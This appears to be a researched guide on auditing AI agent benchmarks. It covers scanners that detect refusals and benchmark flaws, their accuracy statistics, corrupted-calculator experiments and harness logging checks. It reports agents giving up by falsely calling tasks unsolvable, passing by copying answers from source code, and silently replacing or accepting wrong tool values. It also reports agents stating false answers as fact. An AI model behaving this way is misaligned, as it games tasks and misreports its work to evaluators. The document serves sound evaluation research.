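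The researchers therefore wrote a rubric for a language model to sort transcripts into four categories. In a partial refusal, the agent objects but still makes real progress. In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task without openly refusing. In a critical refusal, it never attempts the task. All other transcripts count as no refusal. The scanner reads the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on ten transcripts at a time, the scanner's model sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make the grading task clearer.

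The guide also recommends having the scanner write out its reasoning before it gives a grade and cite the messages it relied on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement) on whether the agent had refused, and it agreed with the researcher on which of the four categories applied in 99.0% of cases. The guide lists both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

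The researchers noticed when reviewing the results that some agents gave up and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable or the container faulty. They added these abandoned tasks to the definition of indirect refusal. The new definition catches more soft refusals, but it could also label an agent as refusing when it has correctly reported a broken container. The 0.998 figure is for the scanner before this change. A fair test of the new wording would need newly labelled transcripts, because the old ones prompted the revision.

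The guide advises evaluators to revalidate the scanner whenever they change its model, and to hide its verdicts from the people who label the transcripts. It also advises reading some unflagged transcripts, because that is the only way to find out what the scanner missed.

### Transcripts longer than the scanner can read

The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes how researchers used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the institute developed with the company Meridian Labs. The tool runs both text searches and language-model scanners. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a model checks whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from finishing its task.

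When a transcript is longer than the scanner's context window, Scout splits it into segments that fit within 80% of the available context and scans each one (Meridian Labs, *Multi Agent*). It then combines the answers, for instance by reporting a fault if any segment contains one (Meridian Labs, *Scanner Tools*).

Splitting ensures that the scanner reads the end of a long run, but it can cause other errors. Some faults show only when a reader compares two distant messages, such as an instruction at the start and an error 300 messages later, and splitting may put those messages in different segments. False alarms also accumulate across segments. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of segments, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag about 26% of transcripts with six segments. The seven-step guide recommends splitting long transcripts anyway, because scanners can overlook material in the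 middle of a text even when the text fits their context window.

The scanner's settings can hide evidence too. Some agents replace their earlier messages with a summary when their context fills up. Scout reconstructs the full conversation by default, but an evaluator can limit the scan to what came after the last summary, missing any earlier fault. Scout's standard language-model scanner can also omit system messages, tool calls or reasoning, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. Omitting tool calls would have hidden most of B4's refusals in the UK AISI study.

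### Four scanners and 742 human reviews

Refusals are fairly easy to detect because the evidence is mostly in the agent's own words. To recognise a fault in a benchmark, a reader also has to know what the benchmark's makers intended. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well scanners detect these faults.

They started from the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which has 30 criteria for sound tasks and grades. They considered 11 of these well suited to transcript analysis and ruled out eight, including those that require comparing the final state of a database. They developed four scanners from the 11 suitable criteria. The answer-access scanner checks for signs that the agent could get the answer without doing the task. The tool-failure scanner checks for required tools or outside services that did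 not work. The guessing scanner checks for tasks with so few plausible answers that a guess could well be correct. The answer-format scanner checks for instructions that are unclear about the required form of the answer.

Scanners and people graded each transcript from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a fault |
| 1 | Possible fault, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| 2 | Clear fault that does not appear to affect the result |
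| 3 | Clear fault that affects whether runs pass or fail |

A grade of 2 or 3 counted as a flag. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners with identical prompts. The test transcripts came from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, KernelBench, τ²-bench and CVE-Bench, though not every scanner ran on all five.

Five people reviewed 742 test transcripts: 333 for answer access, 167 for tool failure, 163 for answer format and 79 for guessing. A transcript reviewed for two kinds of fault seems to count twice. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts while grading, which the seven-step guide advises against, and this may have pulled their grades towards the scanners'.

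A random sample would have contained very few faults, so the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They corrected for the uneven sampling by weighting each reviewed transcript by the number it represented. If people read 25 of 100 flagged transcripts and 25 of 900 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read counts as 4 and each unflagged one as 36.

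This reweighting can change the results considerably. GPT-5.4's tool-failure scanner flagged nine of the ten transcripts in which reviewers confirmed a fault, or 90%. Reweighting lowered the estimate to 74% because the missed transcript came from the much larger unflagged group and represented several others.

That estimate is the scanner's sensitivity, the share of affected transcripts that it flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected transcripts that it leaves unflagged, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and is high only if both are:

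F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Scanner | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Answer access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Answer access | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
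| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The two answer-access scanners have the same F1, but GPT-5.4 finds more of the faults and raises more false alarms, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who will check every flag by hand. For answer format, the models found partly different faults, and counting a flag from either raised sensitivity to 0.61.

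### What an F1 of 0.27 means

Tool failure is the category closest to the harness faults in the earlier cases, and it had the lowest scores. The better of its two scanners combines a respectable sensitivity and specificity with a very low F1, because tool failures are rare. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the scanner's precision:

precision = F1 × sensitivity / (2 × sensitivity − F1) = (0.27 × 0.74) / (1.48 − 0.27) ≈ 0.165

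About one flag in six is therefore right. The share of affected transcripts, p, follows from the same figures. The scanner flags 74% of the affected transcripts and 11% of the others, so

0.165 = 0.74p / (0.74p + 0.11(1 − p))

which gives a p of about 0.03. In 1,000 transcripts, roughly 29 would have a tool failure. The scanner would flag 21 of them and miss 8, and it would also flag 107 of the 971 sound ones. Its verdicts would be correct for about 88% of all transcripts, whereas a scanner that never flagged anything would be correct for 97%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a scanner for rare faults.

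Even this scanner would save a lot of reading, because a person would find 21 faults by checking its 128 flags but would have to read more than 700 transcripts in random order to find as many. Sonnet 4.6's scanner is much less useful because it flagged 17% of affected transcripts and 8% of unaffected ones. Accepting a flag from either model revealed no more confirmed tool failures and raised false alarms among the reviewed transcripts from 46 to 52.

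These estimates depend on only ten confirmed faults. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 0.46 for Sonnet 4.6. The calculation puts the share of affected transcripts at about 6% instead of 3% when it uses Sonnet 4.6's figures, although both models scanned the same transcripts. With so few faults, one or two heavily weighted transcripts can cause a difference that large.

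Mohl and colleagues suggest that the scanner did badly because failed commands are common and often harmless, and it lacked the context to identify the ones that mattered. Differences between the instructions may also have contributed. Under the human reviewers' rubric, rare failures with an unclear effect score a 1, but under the scanner's prompt, a single timeout or connection error is enough for a 2. A run with one harmless timeout could therefore count as a false alarm even though both scores were correct under their own instructions.

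The prompt also limits what the tool-failure scanner can find. Under its definition, a tool works if it carries out the call and returns a result, even an error message such as "command not found". A shell that runs a test suite but drops the middle of the output would probably count as working, so a scanner could apply the definition perfectly and still miss every truncated log.

### How many transcripts to check

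If a scanner or reader finds no faults in a sample, the benchmark may still contain some. Suppose a fault affects a share p of all transcripts, the reader notices a share s of the affected ones, and somebody verifies each report so that no false alarms remain. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is then (1 − ps)ⁿ. To rule out a fault rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

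n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps) ≈ 3 / (ps)

For a fault rate of 5% and a reader who catches 80% of faults, the approximation gives 3/0.04, or 75 transcripts. A scanner that catches half of them needs 3/0.025, or 120. Mohl and colleagues recommend both numbers. Sonnet 4.6's tool-failure scanner, which catches about 17%, would need about 350.

Ruling out a rate of 2.5% takes about twice as many, 119 for a perfect reader and 239 for a scanner that catches half. The study gives 99 and 199, which are correct for a rate of 3%.

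The formula assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten runs of one task mostly repeat the same evidence, so ten runs each of 12 tasks provide a much weaker guarantee than one run each of 120 tasks.

Measuring the scanner's own performance takes much more work. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed faults for a usable estimate of sensitivity. If 3% of transcripts are affected, a person reading at random would need to read more than 3,000 to find that many. Even their targeted sample had 62 confirmed faults for answer access, 20 for answer format, 19 for guessing and 10 for tool failure.

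### Confirmed faults and false alarms

The scanners did find real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must run three programs and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 copied both labels from the plotting program's source code and never ran the programs. The human reviewer graded this a 3 because the agent passed without reproducing the research, which is what the task was meant to test.

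CORE-Bench's grader also marked "light blue" wrong for the colour of one line because the expected answer was "blue". Some of the benchmark's questions had so few likely answers that agents guessed the answer, for instance by reporting a p-value as "<0.05", the usual threshold in scientific papers. In SWE-bench Verified, some bug reports already contained the complete fix, and the answer-access scanner also detected the known leak of later commits.

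Many false alarms arose because the scanner did not account for the benchmark's design. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose, since setting up the environment is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting errors as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified them as intended. The answer-access scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench run, because a hacking test requires the agent to look for information it isn't supposed to have.

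In one τ²-bench transcript, the model playing the customer was labelled "assistant" and the customer-service agent was labelled "user". When the service agent gave an order number and a tracking number, GPT-5.4 mistook it for a customer supplying facts that the agent should have looked up, and graded the transcript a 3. Sonnet 4.6 identified the roles correctly and gave it a 0, as did the human reviewer. The development transcripts had included no conversations of this kind.

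Human reviewers also found some cases hard to grade. In a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without having looked for it, apparently from memory. Both scanners and the human reviewer graded this a 1, because it could be contamination or ordinary knowledge of public software. Reviewers often disagreed and settled ambiguous cases together, so some of the scanners' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

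Whether a scanner detects a fault also depends on what the agent does. While developing the scanners, the researchers planted faults, and in one set of runs they gave agents the correct answers and told them not to reveal this. The agents often worked through the task honestly anyway, and sometimes failed it. The leak was present in every run, but few transcripts showed it clearly. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest running agents that deliberately look for shortcuts, which would make such faults easier to see.

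### Adding transcripts to a benchmark audit

An evaluator can also look for faults in a benchmark's files, without transcripts. Two studies had language models do this and then tested whether evidence from agent runs helped them find more faults.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment. For example, one instruction in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, names a different data file from the one the reference solution uses. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults of various kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of them from the files alone and 11 when it also saw an agent's work. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each went from 7 to 10, Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 7 to 8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 7. BenchGuard's own audits had uncovered the 12 faults,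 so these counts do not measure what share of all faults it can find.

A fairer test used BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The extra evidence had mixed effects. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 faults, up from 11, GPT-5.4 still found 12, and Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer than before. Together, the five models found 21 faults, up from 20.

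Mohl and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of full transcripts on ScienceAgentBench and only summaries on BixBench. But on ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues added only the agent's finished program, its result and the grading log. Tu's experiment therefore shows that an agent's program can help an auditor, but not how much the steps leading up to it would add.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It presents Auto Benchmark Audit, whose auditor is an agent that can open files and run commands. The researchers audited eight benchmarks twice, once from the task files alone and once with recorded runs and test output as well. Giving the auditor this extra material raised the share of tasks in which it found a major fault by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

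The two audits also found different faults. On average, the audit without transcripts flagged only 53% of what the other flagged as major. If the audit with transcripts flagged 30 of 100 tasks, the one without would flag about 21 or 22. Only 16 tasks would be flagged by both, so together they would flag about 36. Changes in the environment during a run showed up only in transcripts, while leaks in the test files were visible mainly in the files themselves. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since two runs of the same GPT-5.4 scanner did not fully agree in the study by Mohl and colleagues.

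Human reviewers checked a sample of the auditor's major findings. They fully agreed with 73% of the 56 findings from task files and 92% of the 25 findings from the audit with transcripts. The first group came from 12 benchmarks and the second only from SWE-bench Verified, so the difference in agreement may have little to do with the transcripts.

Both figures are much higher than the one in six for tool failures, but precision depends heavily on how common faults are. Wang and colleagues found major faults in about a quarter of the tasks they audited. If a quarter of transcripts had tool failures, 69% of the GPT-5.4 scanner's flags would be correct, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

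The strongest test of the auditor used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. These repairs addressed 21 separate faults. With access to transcripts, the auditor identified 14 of them exactly and three in part. It missed the others, including one in which patch files left in a container let agents cheat.

An auditor that reads transcripts can see which runs failed, and might flag those tasks more often for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's flags with the agents' results. On most of the benchmarks, among tasks that the agent had passed, the audit with transcripts flagged about as many as the audit without them, or more. Failed runs may have prompted some of the extra flags, but they can't account for all of them.

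## Wrong labels in a trace: the corrupted calculator experiment

A scanner's accuracy is hard to measure when human readers disagree about what a transcript shows. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) reduced this problem in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* by using tasks so simple that a program could recompute every tool result. They made some results wrong on purpose and recorded what the agents did next. The study tests the detectors, the automatic rules that label the transcripts, more than it tests the agents.

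### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

The tasks come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. An agent reads a problem, sends expressions to a calculator and finishes with a line that starts "FINAL ANSWER:". In 15% of calls, chosen at random, the calculator returns a plausible wrong number. If the true value is a whole number, the wrong one is off by 1 or 2 or has two neighbouring digits swapped. The agent gets no warning. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already used arithmetic to study whether models notice such silent errors.

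A first round tested six models on 30 problems each. The larger audit tested eight models on up to 500 problems each, with two random fault schedules. It produced 1,000 transcripts for each of seven models and 660 for Mistral Large 3. The harness recorded both the true and the returned value of every call, so a reader can compare both with the value the agent used.

A second task has 280 chemistry questions, such as what the energy difference between two molecules is. The agent looks up the values in a database, but a fault may make the database return the value for a similar molecule or a neighbouring temperature. A model cannot work out these energies itself the way it can work out 2 × 3, so an agent that recovers from a wrong value has probably made another lookup.

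### Three labels for one wrong product

The study audits three detectors:

- The correctness detector compares the number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:" with the reference answer.
- The verification detector looks for a repeated calculation. It separately notes when an agent only claims to have checked.
- The impact detector looks for the wrong value in the agent's later arithmetic. If neither the wrong nor the true value reappears, the result is inconclusive.

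In the central example, the calculator returns 5 for 2 × 3. The agent uses 6 instead, without comment, and does not call the calculator again. Its final answer is correct. The impact detector records that the wrong value did not spread, and the verification detector records that the agent did not check the result.

Each label is right under its own rule. But anyone who saw only "no check" would probably conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator, when it had in fact overruled it. Applying the same rules to other possible reactions shows how little the verification label reveals:

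| What the agent does after receiving 5 | Final answer | Verification label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with 6 without comment | Correct | No check | Not used |
| Sends 2 × 3 again, receives 6 and continues | Correct | Checked | Not used |
| Writes that 5 is wrong and continues with 6 | Correct | No check, or claimed only | Not used |
| Sends 2 × 3 again and again until the step limit | None | Checked | Inconclusive |
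| Continues with 5 | Wrong | No check | Used |

The agent stuck in a loop gets credit for checking, while the one that noticed the error and said so may not.

Silent replacement helps the agent here because its own arithmetic is right. Adeniji and colleagues point out that it could do harm if the tool returned sensor readings or financial records, since the agent would replace them with what it expected without telling anyone. Their experiment does not test such cases.

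### How often agents replaced the value

A fault is decidable if the transcript shows which value the agent used afterwards. The detector found silent replacement in 10% to 85% of decidable faults, depending on the model. Across the seven models other than Claude Sonnet 5, it found silent replacement in 1,020 of 3,168 decidable faults (32%).

Llama 3.1 70B, the oldest model in the audit, used the calculator's wrong value in 63% of decidable faults, compared with 2% to 11% for the other seven models. Its accuracy was 54 points lower when the first calculator result was wrong than when it was right, while the others lost 5 to 13 points. The accuracy comparison uses the first call because a model that makes more calls also encounters more faults.

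Differences in the number of calls per transcript can also distort the rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used the wrong value in only 23 of 1,006 decidable faults (2.3%), but many of those faults came from a few transcripts in which it called the calculator over a hundred times. It used a wrong value at least once in 6.4% of the transcripts that had a decidable fault.

The figures for silent replacement are rough. Two people judged 60 of the faults without seeing the detector's verdicts. Among the flagged faults they could decide, the first agreed with the detector on 87% and the second on 75%. Based on their judgments, the detector found an estimated 50% and 71% of all silent replacements, respectively. In most of the cases that the first person counted but the detector missed, the agent had rerun the calculation, which the study's definition of silent replacement excludes. Without those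 cases, the 50% rises to 83%.

### When 83% agreement is poor

One reviewer also labelled 90 of the 180 first-round transcripts. On verification, 81 could be compared with the detector:

| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: did not check | 2 | 63 |

The detector and the reviewer agreed on 67 of the 81, or 83%. However, checks were rare, so two people who labelled most transcripts "did not check" at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

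κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The detector's answer was "checked" in 16 of 81 cases and the reviewer's in 6. If their answers were unrelated, both would be "checked" in about 1.5% of cases and "did not check" in about 74.3%, so chance agreement is 75.8%. This gives κ = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

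A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 cases, eight more than the real detector, though its κ would have been zero. The reviewer confirmed only 4 of the 16 cases in which the real detector reported a check. An evaluator who used it would report that agents checked in 20% of these transcripts, whereas the reviewer found checks in 7%.

Nemotron accounts for 10 of the 14 disagreements. Across all models, the causes were loops, repeated expressions within one reasoning step, errors that the agent recognised in words without recalculating, and quiet corrections. Better rules could probably handle the loops, for example by ignoring repeats after which the agent makes no progress.

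The reviewer agreed with the correctness and impact detectors in every comparable case. This agreement is inflated because the researchers revised the detectors after the review exposed gaps, then compared the revised versions with the final human labels. The two people who had not seen the automatic labels also read 40 transcripts. They agreed with the correctness detector in every case, but with the impact detector in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases.

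On verification, those two people agreed in only 30 of 40 cases, which again gives a κ of 0.29. No detector can agree closely with both of them, so part of the problem is the concept of checking. It may be better to ask a narrower question. When judging individual faults, the same two people agreed on which value the agent had carried forward in 32 of 35 cases, but they agreed on whether it had replaced the value silently in only 24 of 42.

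Other studies found the same contrast between behaviour and outcome. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) had two language models label 216 runs. Their agreement was κ = 0.58 on categories of agent behaviour, but 0.91 on whether the final answer was correct, false or an honest report of failure. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a model and a person sorted agents' reactions to a fault into three categories, with a κ of only 0.47. Merging the categories into a yes-or-no label for whether the agent treated the result as a problem raised κ to 0.69.

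Studies also define a check differently. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), another study that used corrupted mathematical tools, counts as a check repeating the calculation, using a different method or using a formal verifier. Under that definition, an agent that tested 2 × 3 by adding 3 + 3 would have checked the result, even though it never repeated the expression.

A check does not guarantee recovery either. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found 101 runs in which a data-analysis agent made a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of them, every such check also returned corrupted data. Labelling these runs "verified" would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the agent had seen the right value.

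### Lost answers and questions that do not apply

Even the correctness detector can miss a right answer if the agent does not put it on the required answer line. Llama left out this line in 25 of its 840 chemistry transcripts, and 17 of those stated the right value in ordinary prose. The study counts all 25 as unanswered, which lowers Llama's score by 2 percentage points. This failure of the answer-extracting program (the parser) to find an answer is called parser loss.

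Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi had eight such runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, and left them out of the scores because the answers in the text were right. That choice affects their main comparison. Without any verification step, Haiku scored 28 of 28 with a working tool and 21 of 29 with a corrupted one, a drop of 28 percentage points. Three of the excluded runs belong to the first group. Counting them as failures would lower that group's score to 28 of 31 and shrink the drop to 18 percentage points.

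A loose rule for matching answers can cause a much larger error in the other direction. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) scored the same 306 Gemini 2.0 Flash transcripts in two ways. Searching the answer for a reference text gave a score of 63.4%, while a program that checked the tool calls, the resulting state and the evidence for the answer gave 5.6%. The reference texts often described the task rather than its answer, so an agent could match them without solving it.

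A transcript can also lack the information a detector needs to decide whether a model used a wrong value. At one step limit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b encountered 16 faults. Nine were decidable, and the model used the wrong value in two of those nine, a rate of 22%. Counting the other seven faults as harmless would lower the rate to 12.5%, and counting them as harmful would raise it to 56%. In the first round, 12 of the 17 faults that gpt-oss-20b encountered were inconclusive, so a single rate for that model would mean very little.

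*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from airline customer service. A faulty tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In most of those 101, the agent wasn't ignoring evidence when it first relied on the report, because it hadn't yet seen the unchanged reservation, though it could have looked it up. It saw this evidence beforehand in only 17 runs, later in 27, and never in 57.

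Only those 17 runs can support a claim that agents disregard contrary evidence they have already seen. The other 84 may show that agents check too little, which is a different weakness. He and colleagues therefore record "undecidable" as a separate value and report how many runs each claim is based on. Their automated judges were much better at detecting that an agent had relied on a false value than at finding the step where it first did so.

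### Step limits and identical reruns

Adeniji and colleagues varied the limits on the number of steps and on the tokens the model could write per turn. With one schedule of faults, Nemotron solved the following numbers of problems out of 30:

| Step limit | 1,024 tokens per turn | 4,096 tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 27 |
| 50 | 21 | 27 |
| 150 | 24 | 25 |

Nemotron never submitted a wrong answer in these 180 runs. In every run it did not solve, it either reached the step limit or stopped without answering. An accuracy of 21 in 30 therefore means that it answered 21 problems correctly and left nine unanswered, which plain accuracy counts as wrong. The unanswered runs left no work that a grader could test, unlike the stopped coding runs in Arjmandi's study.

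The longer token limit helped at every step limit, while more steps made no consistent difference. Neither limit had much effect on gpt-oss-120b, which gave 27 to 29 correct answers. Variation that small could easily be chance. In repeated runs under identical conditions, one model's result changed between correct and incorrect on 8% of its questions, which would be two or three in a set of 30.

Results may vary more on longer tasks. Kraishan ran agents on tasks with several user requests, in environments such as file systems and travel booking. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in exactly the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults tested, only a missing tool clearly lowered that rate, to 39.9%. Without comparing fault-free runs with each other, an evaluator could have blamed the faults for most of the variation.

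### A label with its evidence

Adeniji and colleagues propose storing several facts with each automatic label. For the central example, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Automatic label | No check |
| Evidence | The calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The next step uses 6, with no second call |
| Did the question apply? | Yes, the agent received a wrong value |
| Was the run cut off? | No |
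| Warning | Possible silent replacement |
| Human correction | None needed for the label, but the agent did recover |

A human correction appears next to the automatic label and does not overwrite it, so a later reader can still measure how often the detector was wrong. The researchers also built a viewer that lines up transcripts by problem and model and opens the evidence behind any label. In a first-round run by Claude Sonnet 5, the viewer's summary flagged 9 of 30 transcripts for a closer look, although all 30 answers were correct.

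With these fields, an evaluator would report that Nemotron solved 20 of the 30 problems in the first round, got none wrong and was cut off by the step limit on the other ten. As with the refusals in UK AISI's hacking tests, the score can then only be given as a range. If no runs had been cut off, it would have been between 67% and 100%.

Recording the evidence for a label makes review faster, because the reviewer can go straight to the relevant call, but somebody still has to read the evidence and the label can still be wrong. The fields for applicability and cut-offs are probably the most useful in large evaluations, since a program can fill in many of them and they determine which runs count toward a rate.

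### From a calculator to a terminal

The kinds of labelling error probably carry over to long terminal tasks, but the percentages do not. An agent can silently replace a wrong value only if it can get the right one from somewhere else. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found similar behaviour on factual questions when researchers altered one tool result in runs that had originally succeeded. Agents still answered correctly in 87.5% of the judged runs, and in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging the earlier error. The later tool results were sound, so the agents could look the facts up again or recall them from memory.

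A model can't fill in the missing middle of a test log from memory. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents with a real file system, databases and a restricted command line. When a tool returned a plausible but incomplete result, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer stated as fact, the highest rate among nine kinds of fault. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported the sum as the total revenue. The rate may well be higher when results are actually damaged, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it left the result unchanged.

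Automatic checks did not help with incomplete results. A program that compared the answer with the tool output left the rate of false answers at 40.7%, because a sum of half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. For truncated output, an agent silently accepting the result is therefore a bigger concern than an agent silently replacing it, and detecting silent acceptance requires the full output.

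Agents notice explicit errors more easily than plausible wrong values. Kraishan found that agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% for plausible wrong values. But agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had been tampered with, partly because the environments produced errors of their own. A scanner that counts every complaint as a detected fault would therefore overstate how well agents notice faults.

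The verification rule would need the most changes. A coding agent normally runs the same tests after every edit, so a detector that looks for repeated commands would find "checks" in almost every transcript. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) instead measures how much an agent verifies near the end of a run. In one of its examples the rate is 0%, but the agent had damaged a system library. Commands kept failing afterwards, and even the official grader could not run. The 0% may mean that the agent could no longer check its work.

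Long tasks also make cut-offs more common. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), runs averaged 88.9 minutes under a 90-minute limit. If none exceeded the limit, at most about one in nine ended within 80 minutes, so most stopped at or near the limit. The runs averaged 239 episodes of work, whereas gpt-oss-120b typically made two or three calculator calls per problem.

Human labels are unlikely to be more reliable at that length. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, describes annotating long transcripts as exhausting and error-prone. Evaluators who need human labels for such runs will probably get more consistent ones if they ask annotators about a single tool result and the step that used it, rather than whether the agent verified its work.

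## Which checks catch which faults

Simple counts and searches could have caught most of the faults in the earlier cases, but each kind of fault needs a different one.

| Fault | Visible sign | Cheapest adequate check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut tool output | Truncation markers, or many results of the same maximum length | Log the length of every output before and after cutting | Output that the agent itself chose to shorten |
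| Empty or unparseable output | Results of length zero, unclosed brackets | Count empty results and parse everything that should be JSON | Valid JSON with records missing |
| Cut-off runs | Many runs with the same duration, step count or token count | Compare the reason each run ended with its grade | Whether the agent would have succeeded with more time |
| Grader errors | Answers marked wrong over rounding or wording, timeouts during grading | Grade the reference solution, the untouched task and a few reworded correct answers | Wrong answers that nobody thought to try |
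| Refusals | Very short or very long runs, few tool calls, constant submissions | Count the calls to each tool, search for refusal phrases and read the matches | Agents that give up in unusual words or in hidden reasoning |
| Flawed tasks | Every model fails, or stronger models fail more often | Compare the instructions and policy with the answer key | Flawed tasks that agents pass |
| Exposed answers | Very short passes, visits to project history or answer pages | Search the container and prompt for the answer, then search passing runs for web and Git use | Answers that the model remembers from training |

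Two of the earlier faults don't fit the table. A plausible wrong value, such as the corrupted calculator's 5 for 2 × 3, leaves no sign, so an evaluator has to recompute the result to detect it. Buleandra found the defect behind the nine-point lead in data analysis only by comparing two models' transcripts, and the nature of that defect is unknown.

### Before the runs

The checks that use the fewest resources run without an agent. The harness should first grade each task's reference solution. If that solution fails, the task, the container or the grader is broken.

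The harness should then grade the task before an agent has done anything, and the result must be a fail. This check would have exposed the airline tasks in τ-bench that an agent could pass by doing nothing. If the right outcome is to change nothing, the grader should also check something else, such as whether the agent told the customer it could not help.

Submitting an empty answer and an obviously wrong one to every task also helps to catch scorer faults. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), two of Inspect's standard scorers gave full marks whenever the reference answer became an empty string after text clean-up. This check would probably have revealed the fault, which was fixed in October 2026.

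An evaluator can test for truncation by having a tool print several thousand numbered lines and checking what the model would receive. Either every line should arrive or a marker should indicate that some are missing, and the line numbers show which ones. The test should cover several output lengths, because a scaffold can handle a moderately long output worse than a very long one, as the Cursor user found.

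Evaluators should repeat the test after software updates. Before an October 2026 release, Inspect did not apply its output limit to bridged tools, which run outside the container but serve an agent inside it. The same agent could receive more output before the update than after it. Another release that month fixed a function that runs commands in the container, so that it keeps all of their output. Inspect's logs list the version of each package, so an evaluator can tell which runs came before a fix.

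The last check in this stage requires a few agent runs. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task to confirm that the limits on turns, tokens and time are high enough. Limits that are high enough for one model may be too low for another, because some models write a plan in one turn and act on it in the next, and so need more turns for the same work.

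### During the runs

An evaluator often can't recover information that the harness failed to record, as Arjmandi's truncation test showed. The most useful items are small, and Inspect has a field for each of them:

| What to record | Field in Inspect's log |
|---|---|
| Output length before and after a cut | `truncated`, in the tool event |
| Error reported to the model | `error`, in the tool event |
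| Exit code of a command | `result`, in the sandbox event |
| Model response cut off or blocked | `stop_reason`, in the model event's output |
| Limit that ended the run | `limit`, in the sample |
| Error that ended the run | `error`, in the sample |

Inspect's sandbox event stores a command's output, but only up to 100 lines, according to UK AISI. An evaluator who needs the full output later has to save it separately.

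Inspect reports expected errors, such as a command that times out or prints binary data, to the model, which can then try something else. Unexpected errors, such as a lost connection to the container, end the run (UK AISI). Counting only the runs that ended in an error would therefore miss an agent that spent half its steps on commands that timed out.

Empty output can also come from the harness. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool* describes a shell tool that waits up to 30 seconds by default and returns an empty string if no output has arrived by then. So a slow test suite may appear to have printed nothing, and the model has to call the tool again to see the results.

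Until late October 2026, a message in Inspect's log could change if the agent later edited that message, so the log might not match what the model had read (UK AISI). The raw requests to the model are useful for checking the log. By default, Inspect keeps them only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.log*), but an evaluator can have it keep them all.

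### After the runs

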